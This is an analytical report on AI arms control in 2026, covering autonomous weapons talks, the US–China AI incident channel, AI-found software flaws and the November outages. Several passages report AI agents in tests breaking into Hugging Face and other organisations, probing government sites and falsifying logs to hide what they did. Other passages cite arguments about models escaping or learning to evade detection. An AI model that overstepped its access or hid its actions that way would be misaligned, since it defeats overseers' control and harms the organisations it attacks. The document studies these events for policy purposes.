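The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its 20 principles that week, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and, where national security allows, sharing information about national oversight. More states joined later, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Foreign Ministry lists 45, among them Britain, France, Germany, Pakistan and Ukraine. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, doubts there will be a fourth summit.

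Support was weakening just before the first AI shock. The two leading AI powers had endorsed the 2023 text but did not endorse the 2026 one. If they agreed on more later in 2026, they would be reversing this trend, which would make it harder to argue that they would have agreed without the shock. However, the American change was partly due to the change of president, so another political decision could also reverse it.

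### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a further human decision. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The convention's members have acted before a crisis in the past. In 1995 they agreed on a binding ban on blinding lasers before any army had made them standard equipment. Armies gave up little under the ban, since they had other ways to do the same job.

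In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they did not agree to a prohibition. China had said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Such a ban would cover almost nothing an army might want.

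UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In September 2026 a group of governmental experts, separate from the cyber groups of the same name, agreed on a non-binding text. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a breakthrough that could lead to international rules.

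The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts are also to recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 states had supported the move towards rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

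Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and pointed out that a binding instrument remained possible. Campaigners called it a delay. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The consensus rule was also an obstacle, because a single member could block an instrument even though 163 states had voted for negotiating one in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

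The conference took place after the AI security events of 2026 had begun, so its outcome belongs only partly to the baseline. But the convention's five-year timetable had set its date, and the United States, Russia and Israel had resisted a new treaty for years. There is little sign that the year's events changed their positions on these weapons.

### What analysts expected a first disaster to do

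In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas used the history of nuclear weapons to argue that norms can slow a weapon's spread once institutions support them. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. Maas also argued that organized communities of experts can bring about arms control, as American and Soviet specialists helped to do before the 1972 treaty on missile defenses.

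His third lesson concerns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that occur when the parts of a complicated system interact faster than operators can understand them. Maas expected many military AI systems to remain prone to such accidents, so he considered promises of "meaningful human control", the kind later made in the Lima statement, largely inadequate.

Maas's second and third lessons suggest that a first AI disaster could happen with humans nominally in charge, and that any agreement afterwards would probably follow ideas that experts on both sides already shared. An agreement on something the unofficial dialogues had never discussed would be evidence against the prediction about agreements.

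Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gave a more direct forecast in May 2026. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* quotes him as saying that, on the historical evidence, "you only see real momentum after a tragic accident". He cited the standards that followed the Bhopal chemical leak of 1984 and Chernobyl. Both were accidents in civilian industry, where safety rules did not require states to give up weapons. The Covid-19 pandemic is a less encouraging precedent, because it harmed every country, yet governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement at the World Health Organization, and the United States did not take part. Ding's claim also implies that rivals will not make much progress on AI before people have died, which events can test.

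Other writers doubted that such a warning shot would have much effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people look to one another before they treat a sign of danger as real. He cited a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it, compared with a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky was writing about signs that powerful AI is near. His argument applies better to near misses and laboratory findings than to an attack that closes hospitals, which is much harder to overlook than smoke. If he is right, officials will respond to those less obvious signs by waiting for other officials to react first.

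Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024) that a developer might well keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. He thought others at the company could explain the attempt as a fluke and point to competitors who would not stop. If he is right, the company will study the attempt and add safeguards, but will soon return the model or its successor to use.

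In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity funder Open Philanthropy, worried that people would misread a warning. He described developers who respond to early misbehaviour by training their systems until the misbehaviour disappears. The systems might have become safe, or they might only have learned not to get caught, and the two would look the same from outside. Software patches pose a milder version of this problem, since fixing one flaw can end the alarm while leaving undiscovered flaws in place. His concern would gain support if governments lost interest after a repair and a similar failure followed.

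These three arguments are mainly about whether companies and officials would act at all. The racing model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that a warning shot will speed up the race between rival states if each side trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. In that case, the months after a shock should bring higher spending, tighter export controls and more speeches about the danger of falling behind. Governments could do all this while also opening a hotline, so a new channel between Washington and Beijing would not by itself refute the model, but a limit that required concessions from both would.

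## AI-found software flaws, the November outages and the US–China talks, April to December 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale, because the model could find zero-day flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Within five weeks, American officials were discussing an emergency line for AI with Beijing. No known attack using Mythos had harmed either country by then, so the officials' alarm came from what the model had been shown to do.

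### What Mythos could do

Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so Anthropic tested whether its models could do this with known flaws in the Firefox browser. Its previous best model had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181.

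These results came from Anthropic, which built the model, and outsiders could not check most of them. Geopolitechs notes that most of the flaws were still unpatched or within the period software makers get to fix them, so the company could not publish many details.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published independent results a week later. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, and did so in three of its ten attempts. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

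The Los Angeles Times reported that people in industry and government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into banks and government databases. AISI's tests don't support a claim that strong, but they do suggest that many smaller organisations with weak defenses were in danger.

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and to groups that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. A private company now faced the choice that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process was meant to settle for the US government, whether to disclose flaws or keep them secret, and it chose to tell the software's makers. None of the partners it named was Chinese. Chinese banks and hospitals that used the same software would receive the patches, but their engineers could not use Mythos to search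 their own systems.

### The talks before the Beijing summit

On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that the two sides would discuss AI safety and the threat from non-state actors when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May. According to Geopolitechs, the *Wall Street Journal* then reported plans for regular talks on AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. China's foreign ministry said on 7 May that it had no information to offer.

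The best evidence that Mythos caused this comes from officials who told the Los Angeles Times just before the summit that alarm over the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel. One senior official said publicly that the two governments "should establish a channel of communication". Jake Sullivan, who had found Trump's team uninterested in the subject during the handover, said this had changed in the previous few weeks.

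But much of what happened in May was due to happen anyway. After meeting Xi in Busan in October 2025, Trump had said he would visit China the following spring, so the summit was planned months before Anthropic announced Mythos. China was also due to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in November, and the United States the G20 in December. Officials who prepare summits look for something their leaders can announce, and a trade truce had made agreement easier. The idea of an emergency line also predated Mythos. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister had seemed convinced at Woodside in 2023 that the two capitals needed one.

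The Busan meeting in October helps to separate these explanations. It also brought the two presidents together and produced a trade truce, but on AI it led only to a general promise to cooperate. By May, Washington wanted a specific channel, and Mythos was the most obvious change since October.

China also seemed closer to catching up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Chinese systems might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos, and the US government's testing centre put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier. If these estimates were right, restricting access to Mythos would protect the United States for a year at most. Geopolitechs adds that American safety reviews would slow American companies, which gave Washington a reason to want similar reviews in China. Concern about China catching up predates Mythos, but the model made it clearer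 what China would soon be able to do.

Beijing's worries are harder to establish. Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks of 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". That sounds more like fear of losing the race than fear of a shared disaster. The claim that both capitals were alarmed rests on the word of American officials, who had a reason to present China as a willing partner.

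Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, said there was almost no support among US policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race that only one side could win. In an April memo, the White House had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training their own models on the answers those models gave, though it did not say that Beijing had endorsed this.

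According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts did not expect an American promise to survive Congress or the next president. Some also feared that a deal between two powers would undercut China's claim to speak for developing countries at the UN. These doubts are a reason to start with a small step such as a telephone line, since China would lose little if Washington later abandoned it. The two governments did not announce the channel until September.

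### New controls and runaway agents

In June Trump signed an executive order meant to give the government more visibility into AI models before their release, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the Hindustan Times. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had helped lead the response to Mythos and put the order into effect. The order didn't depend on China's cooperation. The same month, the United States set new limits on foreign access to advanced models, which made the talks harder. The limits could keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but to Beijing they would look like the chip controls that had dominated the Geneva meeting. Foreign banks would also be less safe if they couldn't use the best tool for finding flaws in their own software.

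During the summer, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, caused several security incidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during tests that were not properly sealed off from the internet. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

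Nobody had ordered these attacks, and no foreign state was involved. Chinese officials at Geneva had dismissed the loss of control over AI as academic, which was harder to do after July. The attacks also gave "AI incident" a concrete meaning, which governments need before they can agree to report such incidents.

The plan for a channel did not originate with the agents, because officials were already discussing it in May, but the agents may have made it more urgent. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says the September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. But I know of no official account that ties the agreement to the agents, although officials had tied the May talks to Mythos.

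The companies' response was close to what Buck Shlegeris had predicted. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, then resumed with stronger safeguards. Another incident in September led to a wider pause. This reaction was stronger than he had feared, but OpenAI still brought its models back before solving the problem.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The White House still published a list of results late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day.

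The American text announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text has the same two items but calls the technology AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The difference probably has no practical effect, but it is awkward in an agreement that depends on both sides recognising the same events. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, due by November in one and in November in the other, which suggests officials had already held at least one.

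Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The September texts also name no office to run the channel. By contrast, the US–Russian measures of 2013 named the offices that would handle messages, and the convention that followed Chernobyl lists what a state must report. If agents at an American company again broke into another American company, it would be unclear from the September texts whether the US had to tell China.

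The agreement is a limited confidence-building measure. It resembles the 1963 hotline more than the test ban, except that the hotline's designers had settled how it would work before the signing.

The earlier invented numbers help explain why governments might agree to this much and no more. With those numbers, a hotline is worthwhile once leaders put the chance of disaster above 5 per cent. If a demonstration like Mythos has also doubled the value of the weapon, a full agreement is worthwhile only if they put that chance above 11 per cent. Leaders whose estimates fall between those figures would accept the hotline but refuse limits on the weapon.

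Mythos probably brought the channel forward, and might have triggered it. But at the same summit the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs. That work concerned ships and aircraft, and can be explained without a recent AI shock. If warmer relations could produce a military channel, they could perhaps have produced one for AI without Mythos. The Busan comparison still favours Mythos, but it covers only two meetings, and a state visit allows far more preparation than a short meeting in South Korea.

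The September agreement came without the tragic accident that Jeffrey Ding had thought necessary for real momentum. It contradicts his view only if an undefined telephone line counts as real momentum.

### The flaws of October and the outages of November

On 21 October organisations around the world rushed to repair serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Researchers had used AI systems to help find them. According to International Business Times UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, led to emergency measures at banks, airlines, telecommunications companies and governments, and affected Wikipedia and parts of the BBC. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline.

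This was part of a much larger increase. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, a record, compared with about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, 2026). The November update fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025 (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, Reuters article in The Business Times, 2026).

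On Thursday 12 November Microsoft's email and office services failed for nearly 24 hours. On Friday a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The stoppage disrupted more than 18,000 flights, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). On Monday problems at JPMorgan Chase affected other parts of the financial system. On Tuesday the National Security Agency (NSA) lost the use of an internal network for classified information, and several Apple services went down.

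Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, denied that day that the outages were an attack or the work of a state. His explanation, quoted in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026), was that many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems at once. He told a House committee on Wednesday that nothing so far suggested that the outages were related. This is compatible with his explanation, since the patching and upgrading may have made separate failures more likely.

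At least one real attack occurred that week. ABC News' *White House replaces national cyber director amid widespread tech outages* (2026) links to a report that JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa had disclosed a cyberattack on companies that provide services to them. No official connected the attack with the outages.

### Whether patching was to blame

Many experts thought hurried patching was the likely cause. Banks and agencies were using AI models to search their own systems for flaws, and they knew attackers had similar tools. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches were going into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Such patches change components that the rest of the system relies on, so a mistake in one can spread. *The Washington Sun*, citing three unnamed people, reported that Wall Street executives and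 the NSA had privately given Congress this explanation. Stanciuc relayed the report in The Next Web, which had not verified it.

The causes that emerged for the individual outages support this explanation only in part.

| Outage | Date | Cause given | Evidence of a link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 November | A defect from July, exposed by extra traffic and reduced capacity | None published |
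| US air traffic | 13 November | A network fault traced to one router | None published |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug | Private remarks to Congress, reported second-hand |
| NSA network | 17 November | Systems that did not restart after a patch | Public statement by Clayton |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update | None published |

The NSA case is the strongest. Clayton said on television that the agency had been patching major flaws discovered in October and that some systems had not come back up. Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*, citing CNN, identifies these as the PHP flaws. The NSA's statement mentioned only "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance, and Mint's *NSA outage* reported that officials had not fully established the cause.

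Microsoft's failure, which affected by far the most people, fits the explanation poorly. In July the company had installed a fix on the servers that direct traffic to its email service. The fix contained a hidden defect that caused no trouble for more than three months. Then, according to an executive's account in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft's Teams service switched its traffic to the same servers about 15 hours before the failure, while nearly 14 per cent of their capacity was out of use. At the busiest time of the American day the remaining servers began to seize up, and their traffic moved to others, which then failed too.

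Engineers could not fix the outage by undoing a recent patch, because the faulty code was months old. Microsoft also said neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were involved, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance. That maintenance could have included security patches, but the company did not say so.

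CNN reported that the aviation authority had traced its fault to a single router in Arkansas, and officials blamed old technology, which can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Patching may well have made outages more frequent that month, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused most of them.

Defenders could reduce the risk by patching less. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, said that about 100,000 had been publicly disclosed in 2026 and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 per cent. But it is hard to know in advance which ones they will use. International Business Times UK reported that Google had already stopped criminals who had used an AI model to help find an unknown flaw in a common administration tool and were preparing to exploit it widely. Anne Neuberger, who led the American side in the 2021 ransomware talks with Russia,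 still thought that AI was a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers.

The earlier formulas treated patches as free. If hurried patching can ground flights, an agreement that let everyone patch more slowly would be worth something extra. Let D be the patching costs that an agreement would save. A state then signs if

(1 − s) × p × L + D > R + M.

A promise between Washington and Beijing would add very little to D, because criminals would not be bound by it and banks would still have to patch just as fast. The November outages were costly, but they gave neither government much reason to seek limits from the other.

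The outages had political effects mostly in the United States. Bank regulators questioned lenders, and senators demanded explanations. On 19 November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. A person close to the White House said Trump had supported firing Cairncross, while Axios reported that the departure was amicable. Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, accused the administration of explaining the outages too slowly and deferring too much to technology companies.

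The outages also cannot have started the US–China dialogue, because the two governments had announced it seven weeks earlier. At most, the outages could have influenced what the presidents said next.

### Shenzhen

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC meeting and two days after the NSA's network went down. At APEC, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

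The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He said the trouble with super intelligence was that it might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. The report said he gave no details of the guardrails or of when officials would negotiate them.

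Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific that day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, 2026). If so, the agreement went further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

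The Chinese account was more cautious. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, says that China's foreign ministry wrote of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems. The nuclear principle from the Lima meeting had a firmer basis, since it appeared in both governments' accounts. A joint statement that Trump and Xi issued with President Putin during the trip mainly covered UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts.

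Even Bessent's version leaves much undefined, including whether a commander could approve a whole operation and leave the individual strikes to a machine, a question raised in the Czech report. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Until they do, the Shenzhen talks add a broader spoken promise to what was agreed in Lima, and only one of the two governments has described it that way.

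The outages might have helped to change Trump's tone. They had embarrassed his administration, and KJZZ mentions them as pressure on him at the time of the announcement. But when reporters in Manila asked him about the outages two days before the summit, he said, "Things like that happen. It's fine." Xi had already called for human control in Washington in September, before the outages. No official is known to have given the outages as a reason for the guardrails. The main argument for a link is the timing, which is weak evidence because APEC had fixed the date of the meeting.

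The rivalry continued alongside these promises. On Monday 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

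This is close to what the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts, since the United States treated its own lead as a safeguard and China's progress as a threat. But the chip measures also had a cause unrelated to Mythos or the outages. The administration was under pressure over a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip maker Nvidia, and a suspected Chinese spy, which gave it reason to look firm on chips. It still let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, though Bessent said they were ordering few.

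Bessent's accusation does not have to prevent cooperation. Criminals can use a Chinese model without the Chinese government's knowledge, and a similar distinction between gangs and governments allowed Biden and Putin to discuss ransomware. But Bessent used the misuse as an argument for staying ahead and did not ask Beijing to help stop it.

### Before the Miami summit

Early in December Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne's report suggested that they would mainly discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

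Military talks had gone further than those on AI. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defense officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements among American officials slowed progress. These talks had named groups and published dates, and dealt with a familiar problem, much like the one the US and Soviet navies settled in 1972.

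Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a wider agreement and hoped to win support for an international "pact" on AI safety at the G20, which Britain would host in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says he would probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead. He would need the support of both Washington and Beijing, and Trump had rejected global rules weeks before.

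How long the US–China arrangements last may depend on Trump. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika relays in Russian, attributes the thaw largely to his personal wish for better relations. It says that Chinese experts expect hostility to return when he leaves office, if not sooner, and that Beijing is trying to secure practical results that a later president might want to keep. An AI channel with staff, agreed procedures and a record of use would be more likely to survive his departure than a promise made in an interview.

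## Whether an AI-enabled attack on shared software could bring a binding agreement

By early December 2026, no AI-enabled attack was known to have seriously hurt both the United States and China. In 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya each hurt rival powers at the same time, but neither led to limits. An AI-enabled attack might lead to them if AI has changed the conditions that prevented them in 2017.

### What AI changes

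Rival states already ran much of the same software in 2017. The biggest change since then is the speed of attacks. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install a patch that would have protected them. A model that turns flaws into working attacks with little human help could leave defenders much less time, or none if attackers find the flaw first. In the earlier formula, having less time to patch lowers s, the share of the harm that a state can prevent by itself, which makes an agreement worth more.

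AI also helps defenders, so security may recover. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, note that Mythos was in some ways easy to deal with, because the companies repairing their software may have needed only a few weeks' head start.

Defenders get no head start if a developer releases an equally capable model with open weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refused requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Better refusals would help only against users who leave the safeguards in place. Open models could therefore give criminal gangs hacking skills that mostly belonged to a few intelligence agencies in 2017.

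Knowing where a model was made also does little to identify who is using it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded.

Finally, an attack may now happen by accident. The major cyberattacks from 2007 to 2025 were all launched deliberately, even when the damage spread further than intended. But nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

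### One flaw, three culprits

Suppose a serious flaw exists in a small piece of free software that banks and hospitals in both countries have built into their systems. An AI system exploits it before most of them can install a patch. For a week, payments fail and hospitals turn patients away in both Chicago and Chengdu, and some patients die. The two countries share the harm whoever is responsible, but the answers to the other four questions depend on who that is.

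If a criminal gang in a third country carried out the attack with an open-weight model, neither government would have to admit anything. Both already say they want to keep such tools from criminals. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that after the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The two governments would probably agree within weeks to exchange evidence and help with arrests.

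The United States and China would find it harder to agree about the model the gang used. It could well be Chinese, since almost all Chinese models are open. Washington might ask Beijing to stop the release of such models, but MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see that as an indirect way of holding back its industry. The United States also encourages its own companies to release open models. Even if the two governments agreed on tests for future models, the gang would not be a party to the agreement and would still have the old model. Under similar conditions, the ransomware talks of 2021 led to a few arrests but no lasting fall in attacks.

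If one of the two governments carried out the attack, an agreement could address the cause directly, because the attacker would be a signatory. But that government would deny responsibility, as Russia did after NotPetya, and the victim might need months to make its case. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes two existing proposals from members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

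Neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas by mid-September. Sisson's rule would also allow the attack in this scenario if an officer had ordered it. Sanctions and retaliation seem much more likely than a ban, since both militaries would have seen what such a weapon can do. Even if the governments signed a ban, each could keep hidden access to the other's networks for a future war.

A binding agreement is more likely if an AI agent caused the incident after leaving a test environment at, say, an American company. Like the Soviet government after Chernobyl, the US government could accept responsibility for an accident without admitting to an attack or giving up a weapon. It also has authority over the company, unlike a foreign gang. The two governments also have a proposal ready, because they have already agreed to set up an incident channel. Within months, they could probably turn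 it into a binding duty to report incidents.

Washington could tighten its own rules for AI companies without consulting Beijing, as it did for pipelines after the Colonial attack. Beijing cannot regulate American companies, so it would have a reason to want a promise from Washington. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that Chinese leaders already see an American lab in a rush as the most likely source of an uncontrollable model.

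An accident would still be hard to prove. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their actions, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The company might need days to work out what had happened, while China was deciding whether to retaliate. A government that had launched a deliberate attack would also have a motive to blame a runaway agent. Any required report would therefore have to include technical evidence, such as copies of records that the agent could not have altered.

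The earlier formula can show why the governments would sign the weaker agreement. Let e be the share of the remaining harm that an agreement would remove. A state signs if

e × (1 − s) × p × L > R + M.

In the invented example, p × L was 10 after a shock. If patches prevent half the harm, 5 remains. A ban on state attacks might remove four-fifths of that, a benefit of 4, but the state would lose 8 in military advantage and 3 through exposure to inspectors, so it refuses. A duty to report runaway agents might remove only a fifth of the remaining harm, a benefit of 1, but the state would lose perhaps 0.5 through exposure and no military advantage, so it signs this agreement even though it does less good than the ban.

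### Why AI is hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies to see which ones states had managed to limit, and sorted them by two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. When that is difficult, states need closer inspection to detect cheating. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, inspectors learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

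Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. In space technology, the two uses became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the talks failed.

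Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely integrated. Five of their 29 cases fall in it: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biological technology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. (Some technologies count as more than one case because they changed over time.) Only one of the five, biological technology, has an arms control agreement. States reached some agreement in 21 of the other 24 cases, although victors imposed three of those agreements on defeated countries.

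This strongly supports their theory, but it rests on only five cases, which the authors classified themselves. It is unclear whether any government wanted to limit motor vehicles. The exception matters because the Biological Weapons Convention is binding, though it has no verification system. Being in the dead zone may therefore prevent verification more reliably than it prevents a treaty.

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe's criteria can be applied to it. They judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. The same AI model, running on the same chips, can attack software or repair it, and a single instruction can switch it between the two. Dodge and Hochberg describe a model that writes a legal brief, drafts a phishing campaign and helps to design proteins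 in a single day. Banks, hospitals and armies all use AI, and copying a model costs almost nothing. By these criteria, AI belongs in the dead zone at least as clearly as cyber weapons do.

Missiles became easier to limit once they looked different from space rockets. Governments might try to create a similar distinction in AI by keeping the models best at hacking in a few separate facilities. But companies sell general models that are also good at hacking, and governments can't confine a model that people can already download for free.

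### What each side could check

Some agreements need much less inspection than others. This table ranks five types, from the easiest to verify to the hardest.

| Agreement | What a rival could check | What it could miss | What full checking would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Whether a warning came about harm it suffered | Incidents that never cross the border | Company records |
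| Common tests before release | Models that it can download and test | Models that a company or army keeps to itself | Unreleased models |
| Ban on certain targets | Damage to its own hospitals or banks | Who did it, and hidden access | Military networks and plans |
| Sharing of discovered flaws | Whether the flaws it receives are real | Flaws that the other side keeps | Stocks of cyber weapons |
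| Limits on computing power or capability | Large data centres | What the chips are doing | Commercial and military secrets |

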